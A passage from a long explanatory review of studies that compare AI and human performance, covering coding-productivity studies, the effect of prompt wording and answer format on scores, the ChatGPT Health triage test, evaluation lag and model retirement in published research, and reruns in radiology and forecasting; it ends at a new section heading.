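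The study also supports the explanation for the two small trials. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was 12%, which was not distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

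Doubling the number of pull requests isn't the same as doubling productivity, especially when management has made that number a target. The developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But each reviewer handled about twice as many, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure would miss many kinds of defect.

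The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured what happened to the extra code. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Demirer had also worked on the Copilot trial. By 2025, many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from exactly one year earlier.

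Autocomplete raised commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (finished versions that users can install) rose by 30%. The number of new apps grew overall across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not.

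Demirer and colleagues explain the falling percentages by bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with effort such as reviewing, and they estimate that extra output is a poor substitute for that effort (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If that effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the output of the next stage by no more than

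(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which that stage's output at first rises for each 1% of extra code. If θ were 0.5, the limit would be 1.26, a gain of 26%.

Bottlenecks may not be the whole explanation. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, which inflates the early measures. A release may also contain more than it used to, which a count of releases would not measure.

The percentages also give small contributors a lot of weight, because they are averages of each developer's own change. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. For agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

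These two studies are larger than METR's trials, cover months of ordinary use and, most importantly, include the enthusiasts who would refuse to work without AI. But they didn't assign AI use at random. People may start using AI just as they begin a busy period, which would make it look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a programming tool that isn't AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after developers adopted it. Part of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but even if none of it is, it's much smaller than the 109% rise they found for agents that work alongside the developer.

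The larger studies also lack a fixed unit of work. They count commits and pull requests, which can become larger, smaller or more numerous when AI writes them, whereas METR timed tasks that developers had defined before they knew whether they could use AI. A 46% rise in pull requests therefore can't be compared directly with an 18% fall in the time per task.

Evidence from other companies suggests that reviewing is a real bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

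## How prompts, settings and test rules change the result

The developers in METR's study decided for themselves what to ask the AI. But when researchers test AI alone, they write the prompt, choose the answer format, switch reasoning on or off and decide how many attempts count. These choices can change the model's score by more than the gap between the model and the people in the same study.

### Wording

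For *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) took 500 problems from each of three standard tests and used a language model to reword each problem in about 20 ways on average, without changing the correct answer. They gave all the versions to eight fairly small models. Phi-4, one of the strongest, solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems as originally written. It solved 99.2% in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version. In one problem, the task was to find the total thickness of four books. Phi-4 got it right in the original wording and in a version that placed the books in an artist's studio. When the rewording turned the steps into a series of questions, its output was that it didn't have enough information.

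The 38.2% is the share of problems that Phi-4 solved in all 21 versions (the original and 20 rewordings), not the score it would get on a reworded test. A model with a 95.5% chance of solving each version, independently of the others, would solve all 21 versions of a problem only 0.955²¹ = 38% of the time. Phi-4's errors probably cluster in particular problems, so its average over all versions could well be lower than 95.5%, but it must be far above 38%.

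Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. This is partly because a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points. How much they lose also depends on which AI models wrote, checked and marked the reworded problems. On average, at least one rewording turned a right answer wrong for 45.9% of problems, but for only 34.0% when other models did this work. Nobody compared these models' judgements with a person's.

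Larger models seem to be less sensitive to the prompt, at least on a test that is easier for them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with three prompts. One asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and work through the choices, and the third allowed only a single-letter reply. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help, so the same models' scores might vary more on harder questions.

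Ku's results for a small model show how easily chance can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. On a test of 77 questions, the model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant spread of 17 points. On the larger set of 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%. A team with only the 77 questions might have reported that small models do better when told to answer with one letter. When eight models are each tested at a 5% threshold, there is about a 34% chance that at least one will appear sensitive to the prompt even if none is.

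### Five prompts and 76 cases

An invented example shows how much the choice of prompt can add to the uncertainty of a small study. Suppose researchers test one model on 76 cases with five reasonable prompts, and it scores 61%, 64%, 67%, 70% and 73%. The average is 67%. The scores differ from it by −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 points, so their standard deviation is

√((36 + 9 + 0 + 9 + 36)/4) = 4.7 points.

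The sampling error for a score of 67% on 76 cases is 5.4 points, as in the emergency study. Here the choice of prompt matters almost as much as the choice of patients. If the two sources of error are independent, they combine to

√(4.7² + 5.4²) = 7.2 points.

The 95% margin for a single prompt therefore grows from about 11 points to 14. The second figure is slightly too high, because some of the spread between the prompts is due to chance. If two equally good prompts would still disagree on a tenth of the cases, removing that part lowers the combined standard error to about 6.7 points.

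Suppose the researchers report only the best of their five prompts, which scored 73%, with an ordinary confidence interval of 63% to 83%. If a doctor scored 55% on the same cases, the model's reported lead is 18 points, but it would be 12 with the average prompt and 6 with the worst. Trying more prompts makes the problem worse, because the best of 20 will usually score higher than the best of five even if none of the new ones is really better.

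Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and testing it on another. They can also report the average over all five, which reduces the combined error to about 5.8 points.

### Answer format, reasoning, search and attempts

The form of the answer can matter more than the wording of the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked five models how urgently a patient with worsening asthma needed care. They asked each model 25 times in each of two formats. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When the models had to choose one of four letters, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The other two, both Claude models, chose it every time. Because the test used only one patient, it shows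 how large the effect can be but gives little evidence of its usual size.

The effect also varies between tasks. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests in Finnish, used five prompts for each task in each of two formats. The five prompts gave similar scores on many tasks and widely different scores on others. In one comparison, four models scored above 0.60 when the test presented the answers as text to complete, but close to chance when it presented them as multiple choice.

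Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and some let the user turn this off. When Ku turned it off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. For a model that starts at 98%, a loss of 8 points means five times as many wrong answers. In a preliminary test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with extended reasoning (81.7%) than without it (86.7%). The difference was three cases out of 60 in a single run, so it could easily be chance.

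The effect of tools and web search is harder to determine because neither of these studies tested the same model with and without search. Bean and colleagues included Command R+ because it searches the internet before answering. Tested alone, it named a relevant condition in 90.8% of cases, compared with 99.2% for Llama 3, which did not search. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that searching lowered the score.

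When a model attempts a problem several times, its score depends on how the researchers count the attempts. If a model solves a problem on 60% of independent tries, at least one of five tries will be right 99% of the time, but a majority of the five will be right only 68% of the time. The 99% is useful only if somebody can recognise the right answer among the five. Ku took the most common of five answers and found no meaningful improvement, probably because strong models had few errors left to correct and a model often repeats the same mistake.

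### Who writes the prompt

Experts can write instructions that most users would never think of. Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefaced 60 patient-style messages with an instruction to think like a clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently it needed attention. GPT-5.3 Instant was right in 90.0% of cases with this instruction and 74.2% when it answered in free text without it. It scored 86.7% without the instruction when it had to reply with a single letter, so the instruction may explain only part of the gain.

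The largest change came from letting the public write the prompts. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, success at naming a relevant condition fell from 94.9% for the models alone to less than 34.5% for people using them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model. About 26 points of the drop therefore came before the model gave its advice, mostly because users left out information or the model misread their messages. At least another 31 points came between the advice and the user's final answer.

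Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The scoring also favoured long lists, because one correct condition was enough and wrong ones carried no penalty, which may explain some of the second loss.

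The gap was much smaller on the more practical question of what to do next, which had five options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Even with perfect information, the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. Participants were right about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who had AI and those who didn't.

Bean and colleagues describe two users who reported very similar headaches to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, but Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency. The first user didn't say how the headache began and GPT-4o didn't ask, though a doctor would have, so both contributed to the failure.

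The result wasn't reproduced when another language model played the patient in place of the people. 60.7% of the model's final answers included a relevant condition, and its scores on the individual scenarios had no relation to those of real users. The many studies that use simulated patients because they are cheaper may therefore misjudge how real users would perform.

Nobody in the study was ill, and the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but they say it's unclear whether this would help real users or only widen the gap between how well the model does alone and how well people do when using it.

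### The ChatGPT Health triage test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice (how urgently to seek care). For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), the team wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 versions. These varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care, such as lack of insurance. The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health "undertriaged" 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

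The 51.6% undertriage rate comes from 33 of 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each condition appeared in two vignettes, one with test results and one without. The chatbot undertriaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma answers (87.5%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis answers (15.6%), and 51.6% is the average of those two rates. Another pair of conditions could have given a very different number. When Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers, which brings the undertriage rate across all six conditions to 17%.

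A reviewer made much the same point in the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study, and added that the 960 answers were not really 960 tests, because most of the variations barely changed the answers. Later accounts often leave this out. DHInsights (2026) reported that the tool was "under-triaging 52% of emergencies". *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces another triage test, gives the figure as 51.6% of "clear emergency vignettes", but there were only four such vignettes, and the figure is a percentage of answers.

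The test's rules were unusual for a chatbot conversation. The prompt, in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. The same reviewer had asked for open-ended answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single template and had not tested other prompts. They said the letters were easier to reproduce and less open to interpretation. They also argued that real patients leave out symptoms, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better in ordinary use.

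OpenAI objected that the chatbot is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. OpenAI also said, according to Medical Economics, that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still improving the model before a wider release.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six other models on the plain version of each of the 60 vignettes. They tried the original prompt, the same text without its answering rules, and a patient-style message with the same facts. A doctor checked the rewritten messages, and two AI judges converted the free-text answers into letters.

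| Question | Answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Undertriaged on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer rules removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Over all 60 vignettes, the format changed the score by less than 6 points. On the four emergency vignettes, it changed the undertriage rate from about 17% to 50%. Each of these rates is based on 24 to 48 answers, but the free-text answers help explain the difference. The judges never rated a free-text answer below "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department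 if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation, so they often counted this advice as undertriage.

About 60% of all the free-text answers depended on information the model didn't have. In real use, the patient would reply, and the advice might change. *CARE-Bench* makes the related argument that a single snapshot can't show whether a system changes its advice correctly as a patient reveals more.

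The direction of the format effect also varied. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which used 17 scenarios written by AI, models scored 6.4 points higher with ordinary patient messages than with exam-style rules. On the original vignettes, models scored 3.1 points lower when they answered patient messages in free text than with the original prompt. The team first presented the earlier gain as evidence that natural conversation rescues performance, but now says this isn't true in general.

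Their re-run doesn't rule out a fault in ChatGPT Health, which they couldn't test because it wasn't available in their region. On the plain versions of the four emergency vignettes, ChatGPT Health's released answers were right three times out of four, but that is too few answers to compare with the other models' rates. The re-run also collected new answers for each format, so it can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

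One of the original findings held up fairly well. All six models usually rated the asthma patient without test results as less than an emergency, whatever the format, as ChatGPT Health had. The three physicians who set the correct answers for the original study considered the case an emergency, but the doctor who checked the re-run's answers did not, so whether the models were wrong depends on which doctors are right.

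Another finding has little to do with the four letters. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer. The study gave OpenAI good reasons to fix the banner and re-examine how ChatGPT Health handles asthma, but 51.6% is not a sound estimate of the share of emergencies it misses.

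### Test rules for people

Human scores depend on the rules too, but researchers seldom measure by how much. Microsoft's study is an exception. Its doctors scored about 14 points higher when they could use references. Most comparisons set one rule for everyone, so a reader can't tell whether a doctor did badly because of a hard case or poor conditions.

Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 for two scenarios and the surveys around them, which gave people little reason to spend long on their answers. Low pay can't by itself explain why participants with AI did worse than those without, because both groups got the same amount, but it could explain part of the gap between the participants and the models working alone. Someone with a real headache would have a stronger reason to read the advice carefully, although fear or pain might make that harder.

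Time limits also affect people and models differently. LSAT candidates have limited time, but Ku sent the models one question at a time with no comparable limit. People might have matched OpenAI's score at the 2026 AtCoder finals if they'd had the extra days Psyho thought they needed, but an employer who needs the program tomorrow would still prefer the AI.

Identical rules don't necessarily make a comparison fair. In the Google studies where actors played patients, the doctors and the AI used the same chat window, but this format was unfamiliar only to the doctors. Letting half the doctors speak to the actors instead of typing would have shown how much this mattered. In the ChatGPT Health test, the AI had to work in an unfamiliar way because it couldn't ask questions.

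The model and the doctors should also get comparable preparation. If researchers revise a prompt several times after seeing how the model scores, the doctors should get practice cases and an explanation of the marking. Otherwise the model's score partly reflects coaching that the doctors didn't get.

The ChatGPT Health study had no human baseline, so it can't show whether a nurse on a telephone line would have done better. The re-run provides slight evidence that the test is hard for people too. One doctor reviewed 15 disputed answers for it, and the doctor's own urgency rating matched the official answer in only 6 (40%). Because these were deliberately difficult cases and only one doctor judged them, that figure isn't an estimate of how doctors would score on the whole test.

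### What a model can do and what users get

People often disagree about fair testing because they are asking different questions. Developers often say that a study should use the best available prompt, full reasoning and the right tools. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, which matters to a company that will write its own prompts and to anyone judging whether a model has a dangerous ability. A failure with a poor prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, and even the best known prompt may not be the best possible one.

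Critics reply that the public doesn't write expert prompts. To find out what users get, researchers have to give the actual product to ordinary people and measure what they do afterwards. A government deciding whether to recommend a chatbot to patients needs this result, and a high score from an expert's prompt can't replace it. The result can go out of date, though, because changing the product's interface or hidden instructions can improve what users get even if the underlying model stays the same.

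Bean and colleagues come closest to measuring both what a system can do at its best and how it performs in ordinary use, because they tested the same models with complete scenarios and with real users. The ChatGPT Health test measures neither very well. Its prompt was too restrictive to show the system's best performance, and very few patients write in organised lists and ask for a letter from A to D. The study is better evidence of how the chatbot behaves under one set of exam rules.

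Many medical tests have the same problem. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used only messages that contained all the clinical facts needed to choose the right level of urgency. The Oxford study found that real users' first messages are often incomplete. A chatbot could do very well on complete messages and still give poor advice to someone who forgets to mention the most important symptom.

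Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which the model can ask questions and receives answers that researchers have written in advance. Such tests would be fairer to a chatbot than those that give it a single message, and easier to repeat than a trial with real people. But researchers would still have to decide what the patient knows and mentions, and the Oxford study suggests that they can't yet predict that without watching real users.

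## How quickly the results go out of date

The Oxford study of people consulting chatbots was published in 2026 but tested models from 2024. The time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tested it is called the evaluation lag. Four audits from 2026 measured this lag, or something closely related, across large numbers of papers. All four found that published results often describe models that developers have since replaced or withdrawn, though it is less clear how far behind those models are and why.

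### The gap between tested models and the best ones

Gringras and Salahshoor searched a database of academic publications for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026. They used an AI model to sort the 112,303 results and select 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, for instance in medicine, law or programming. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best publicly available model at the time of the test.

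In the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap between the models tested and the best available model was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index, but only the differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year during this period, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, which means the models in papers were improving about two thirds as fast as the best ones.

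The 10.45 gap depends on assumed test dates, because most papers don't say when the researchers ran the test. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. Other assumptions give very different gaps.

| Date of the test | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Assumed: day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed: 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
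| Assumed: 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The gap shrinks as the assumed test date moves back, because fewer of the better models existed then. Papers that state a test date have about the same gap as the whole collection does when every test is assumed to have taken place a year before publication. Most tests may happen that early, or researchers who record the date may be more careful in general and also choose better models.

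The 14.84 may be the most useful figure for someone reading a new paper, since it is roughly how far the tested model trails the best one on the day the paper comes out. If the 3.52 is typical of the gap when researchers run their tests, most of the gap at publication develops after the tests.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers named such a model. Most of the others referred only to "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5. When they instead used the publication date to guess which model "ChatGPT" meant, the median gap fell to 9.01.

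Papers rarely describe the settings either. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts report whether it was on. Ku's tests showed how much that setting can matter. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts, about 1%, report every setting that applied to their model. The odds that an abstract draws conclusions about "AI" in general rise by about 23% with each later year of publication.

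### Why medical trials test old models

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag in time rather than capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main database of medical research, and could calculate a lag for 5,775 of them. The average lag rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the spring of 2026.

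Some increase in the lag was inevitable, because a model that gets no further updates becomes three months older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329, so switching to newer families prevented 56% of the expected growth (1 − 0.329/0.753).

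The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. This seems to be because a trial needs approval, recruitment, follow-up and peer review.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model rather than slow research. If slow research were the cause, they reason, trials should lag behind other studies no matter which model they test. But among studies of model families that were still getting new releases, trials were only 0.02 quarters behind, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.55. Trials looked so outdated overall because 62% of them had tested a family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. On this view, researchers could fix much of the problem by choosing the newest model when they register a trial, or by designing the trial so that they can replace the model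 later.

This argument has serious weaknesses. Only 22 trials tested a family still in development, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that so few can't rule out some effect of slow research. Their method also makes slow research hard to detect. If a study names GPT-4, they measure its lag from the newest GPT-4 release available when the study came out. For a trial that used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and took two years to appear, they would therefore measure from a later version the trial never tested, understating the delay. Similarly, a trial that started with GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was a reasonable choice, and came out in 2025 would count as a study of a discontinued family, even though the only problem was the delay.

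The papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's collection that state their test dates have a median gap of 3.52 points, which corresponds to only about three months of progress. About three quarters of these papers are medical. The small gap also suggests delay, since researchers who record the date seem to start with fairly current models and then lose time before publication.

Researchers' choice of models matters too, as a much smaller audit shows. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days at publication (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Yet in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were about 455 to 722 days old. Journal publication can't have caused that delay, though the researchers may have taken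 a long time to write up their results.

Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand to cover a wide range of topics, so his percentages don't describe the whole field. In 35 of them, at least one tested model family already had a publicly available successor. Only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model.

The audits looked for different things, so their figures for how often researchers identify the model they tested are not directly comparable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model gave no identifiable version, but they searched only titles and abstracts, and the full papers may include one. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, in which 96.9% of 159 papers in leading medical journals gave the model version. Iacono required a dated release or something equally exact, which only 7 of the 40 studies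 he examined provided.

### Models that nobody can run again

A version number is of limited use once the developer has withdrawn the model. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of medical papers for model names and looked up when the developers had retired those models or planned to. They counted 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in 5,242 papers. In about 42% of mentions, the model's retirement date fell before publication or within two years after it. In 256 cases, the model was already gone when the paper came out.

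Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. Of the 172 papers that used it, 57 appeared after its retirement. GPT-4 was the most common model in the sample, with almost 2,500 papers, and OpenAI had scheduled its retirement for 23 October 2026.

A result can still be right after the model behind it is retired, but other researchers can no longer check it. If a later study gets a different result with a new model, researchers can't run the old one to find out whether the model or something else in the experiment made the difference. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026), for example, describes a repeat of a study based on three GPT models that OpenAI planned to shut down that year. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, but they made up only 12% of the mentions.

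A model can also change while keeping its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured how strongly GPT-4o, acting as a judge, influenced the preferences of an AI agent. It found a strong effect across eight runs in May 2026, but an effect of exactly zero in each of eight more runs in June, which used the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. That may be right, but a software fault could also produce a zero in every run, and this is a single case.

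### Three kinds of ageing

The audits mostly measure one way a result can go out of date, which is that a better model replaces the one tested. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the new model made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on typical web-search questions. An error rate measured for GPT-4o in July could still be correct, but it was no longer a good guide to OpenAI's newest model. This kind of replacement also seems to be speeding up. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), which tracked 62 models through about 108,000 papers, reports that the period in which scientists adopt a model is getting shorter.

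People also change how they use AI. By METR's second trial, many programmers were unwilling to work without it, which was one reason the 2025 slowdown no longer applied to them. Using AI may also affect how well people work on their own. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 2025 Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their rate of detecting precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a system with a steady 28% detection rate would have gone from level with these doctors to almost six points ahead without improving.

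The third possibility is that the test itself becomes less reliable over time. Its questions may leak into the training data of later models. In 2024, Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 255 studies of ChatGPT and estimated that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test items to OpenAI's models in one year. A leaked test can make a new model look better than it is, but the leak doesn't affect the scores of models trained before it.

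A test can also become so easy that it no longer separates strong models, which researchers call saturation. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9% in August 2025, according to Iacono. In April 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor cited a score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this rise comes from changes in prompts and tools. A later model can score at most 19.2 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on this test, however much better it is.

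If the model is out of date, researchers can run the old test on a new one, as long as the questions haven't leaked. If the people have changed, researchers need to test people again, and if the test is no longer useful, they need new questions. Iacono proposes judging how current each claim is instead of each paper, because a finding about how patients respond to advice may still hold several models later, while a ranking of models may be out of date after the next release.

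### Old comparisons on newer models

The main objection to the audits is that an old result may still be true. Gringras and Salahshoor make this point: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They didn't repeat any of the studies they counted, so they can't say how many conclusions a newer model would change. The best model may also be the wrong comparison for a hospital that has installed an older, cheaper one. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to measure the gap against affordable models too, but they didn't have the past prices.

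The audit tested whether papers with unfavourable conclusions about AI had used weaker models than papers with favourable ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so the audit doesn't support the idea that old models explain much of the bad news about AI.

Repeating a comparison is the direct way to find out whether its result still holds. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, 2025) compared radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult scans. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported results for Google's new model on the same cases with the same prompt. The model scored 51% through the ordinary website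 and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. The team had kept the cases private, so a leak is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Two months later, radiologists still did better than AI, but trainees no longer did. The best model scored 51% to the trainees' 45%, a lead of three cases out of 50, which is too few to rule out chance. It is safer to say that the best model was no longer clearly worse than trainees.

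In 2026 the team released a second version of the test, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder reports that, on accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and nearly matched the radiologists. The same model had been at least 26 points behind them on the first version, so the gap must have closed mainly because the test or the radiologists had changed, rather than because AI had improved. For example, the new cases may have been harder for people, or the radiologists may have lost accuracy by using the new option to answer "I don't know".

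The new test also scored confidence, and a confident mistake lost as many points as a confident correct answer gained. On that measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The radiologists therefore still led, but their advantage was now in knowing when they might be wrong.

Before Datta published that radiology test, another had given a more favourable result. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes a follow-up by Hou and colleagues that used a radiology society's published teaching cases. After a year of progress, the best model was on par with expert radiologists. So in late summer 2025, a reader could have found recent evidence both that AI matched experts and that it did worse than trainees. The choice of cases probably explains more of this difference than the few months between the models.

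The best series of repeated comparisons comes from forecasting, where leaks are much less of a problem because nobody knows the answers when the test begins. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. The score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the next three quarters. It was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer.

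The professionals led every season, but in the last two their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Anyone extrapolating from the first four results would have expected the bots to fall further behind. As recently as spring 2026, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) said that professionals had led every season "by a large margin", which the next results contradicted. The average also leaves out that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

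A second forecasting test also suggests that a correct claim about AI's limits can go out of date in about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have an exceptional forecasting record. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), he wrote that this "was probably true at the time" but that AI was now close.

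Some results hardly change with a new model. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* tested ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 on 120 questions from a Polish specialist exam. The older model got 93 right and the newer one 95, while doctors who took the exam averaged 87 (72.5%). The newer model's lead over the doctors was not statistically significant. Testing only the older model would have led to much the same conclusion about AI and this exam.

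A weakness can persist too, particularly when the task causes it. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes an AI system that wrote scenes from a person's life, which researchers then checked against records. The 2025 version failed the check on all 60 sampled days, and so did two models from 2026. The newer models received little more than a quotation for each day, along with instructions and examples from other days. They could hardly have written a detailed scene without making things up, so a better model would not have helped unless it had refused or asked for more information.

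Repeating a test can also give a different result for reasons unrelated to progress. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) reports a repeat of an earlier programming study. With worked examples in the prompt, the success rate on the 195 tasks compared was 51.6% in the earlier study and 43.6% in the repeat. The benefit of including examples fell from about 4 points to about 1. A team that had changed the model at the same time might have blamed the new model for the whole difference.

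Even the direction of an effect can change, or seem to change, with newer models. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, reports a small follow-up in which an effect was positive for GPT-4o and negative for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The paper says the samples were too small to establish a trend.

The radiology and forecasting comparisons found AI clearly worse than people, and those findings did not hold up, as one would expect while models are improving. The exam comparison already had AI slightly ahead, and its result did hold up. There are too few reruns to say how often such results change, and researchers may be more likely to publish a rerun when the answer has changed. Datta and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Pro soon after its release and reported that it had overtaken the trainees, but they might not have published a separate article if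 it had scored 31%.

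## What reviews and large trials found afterwards

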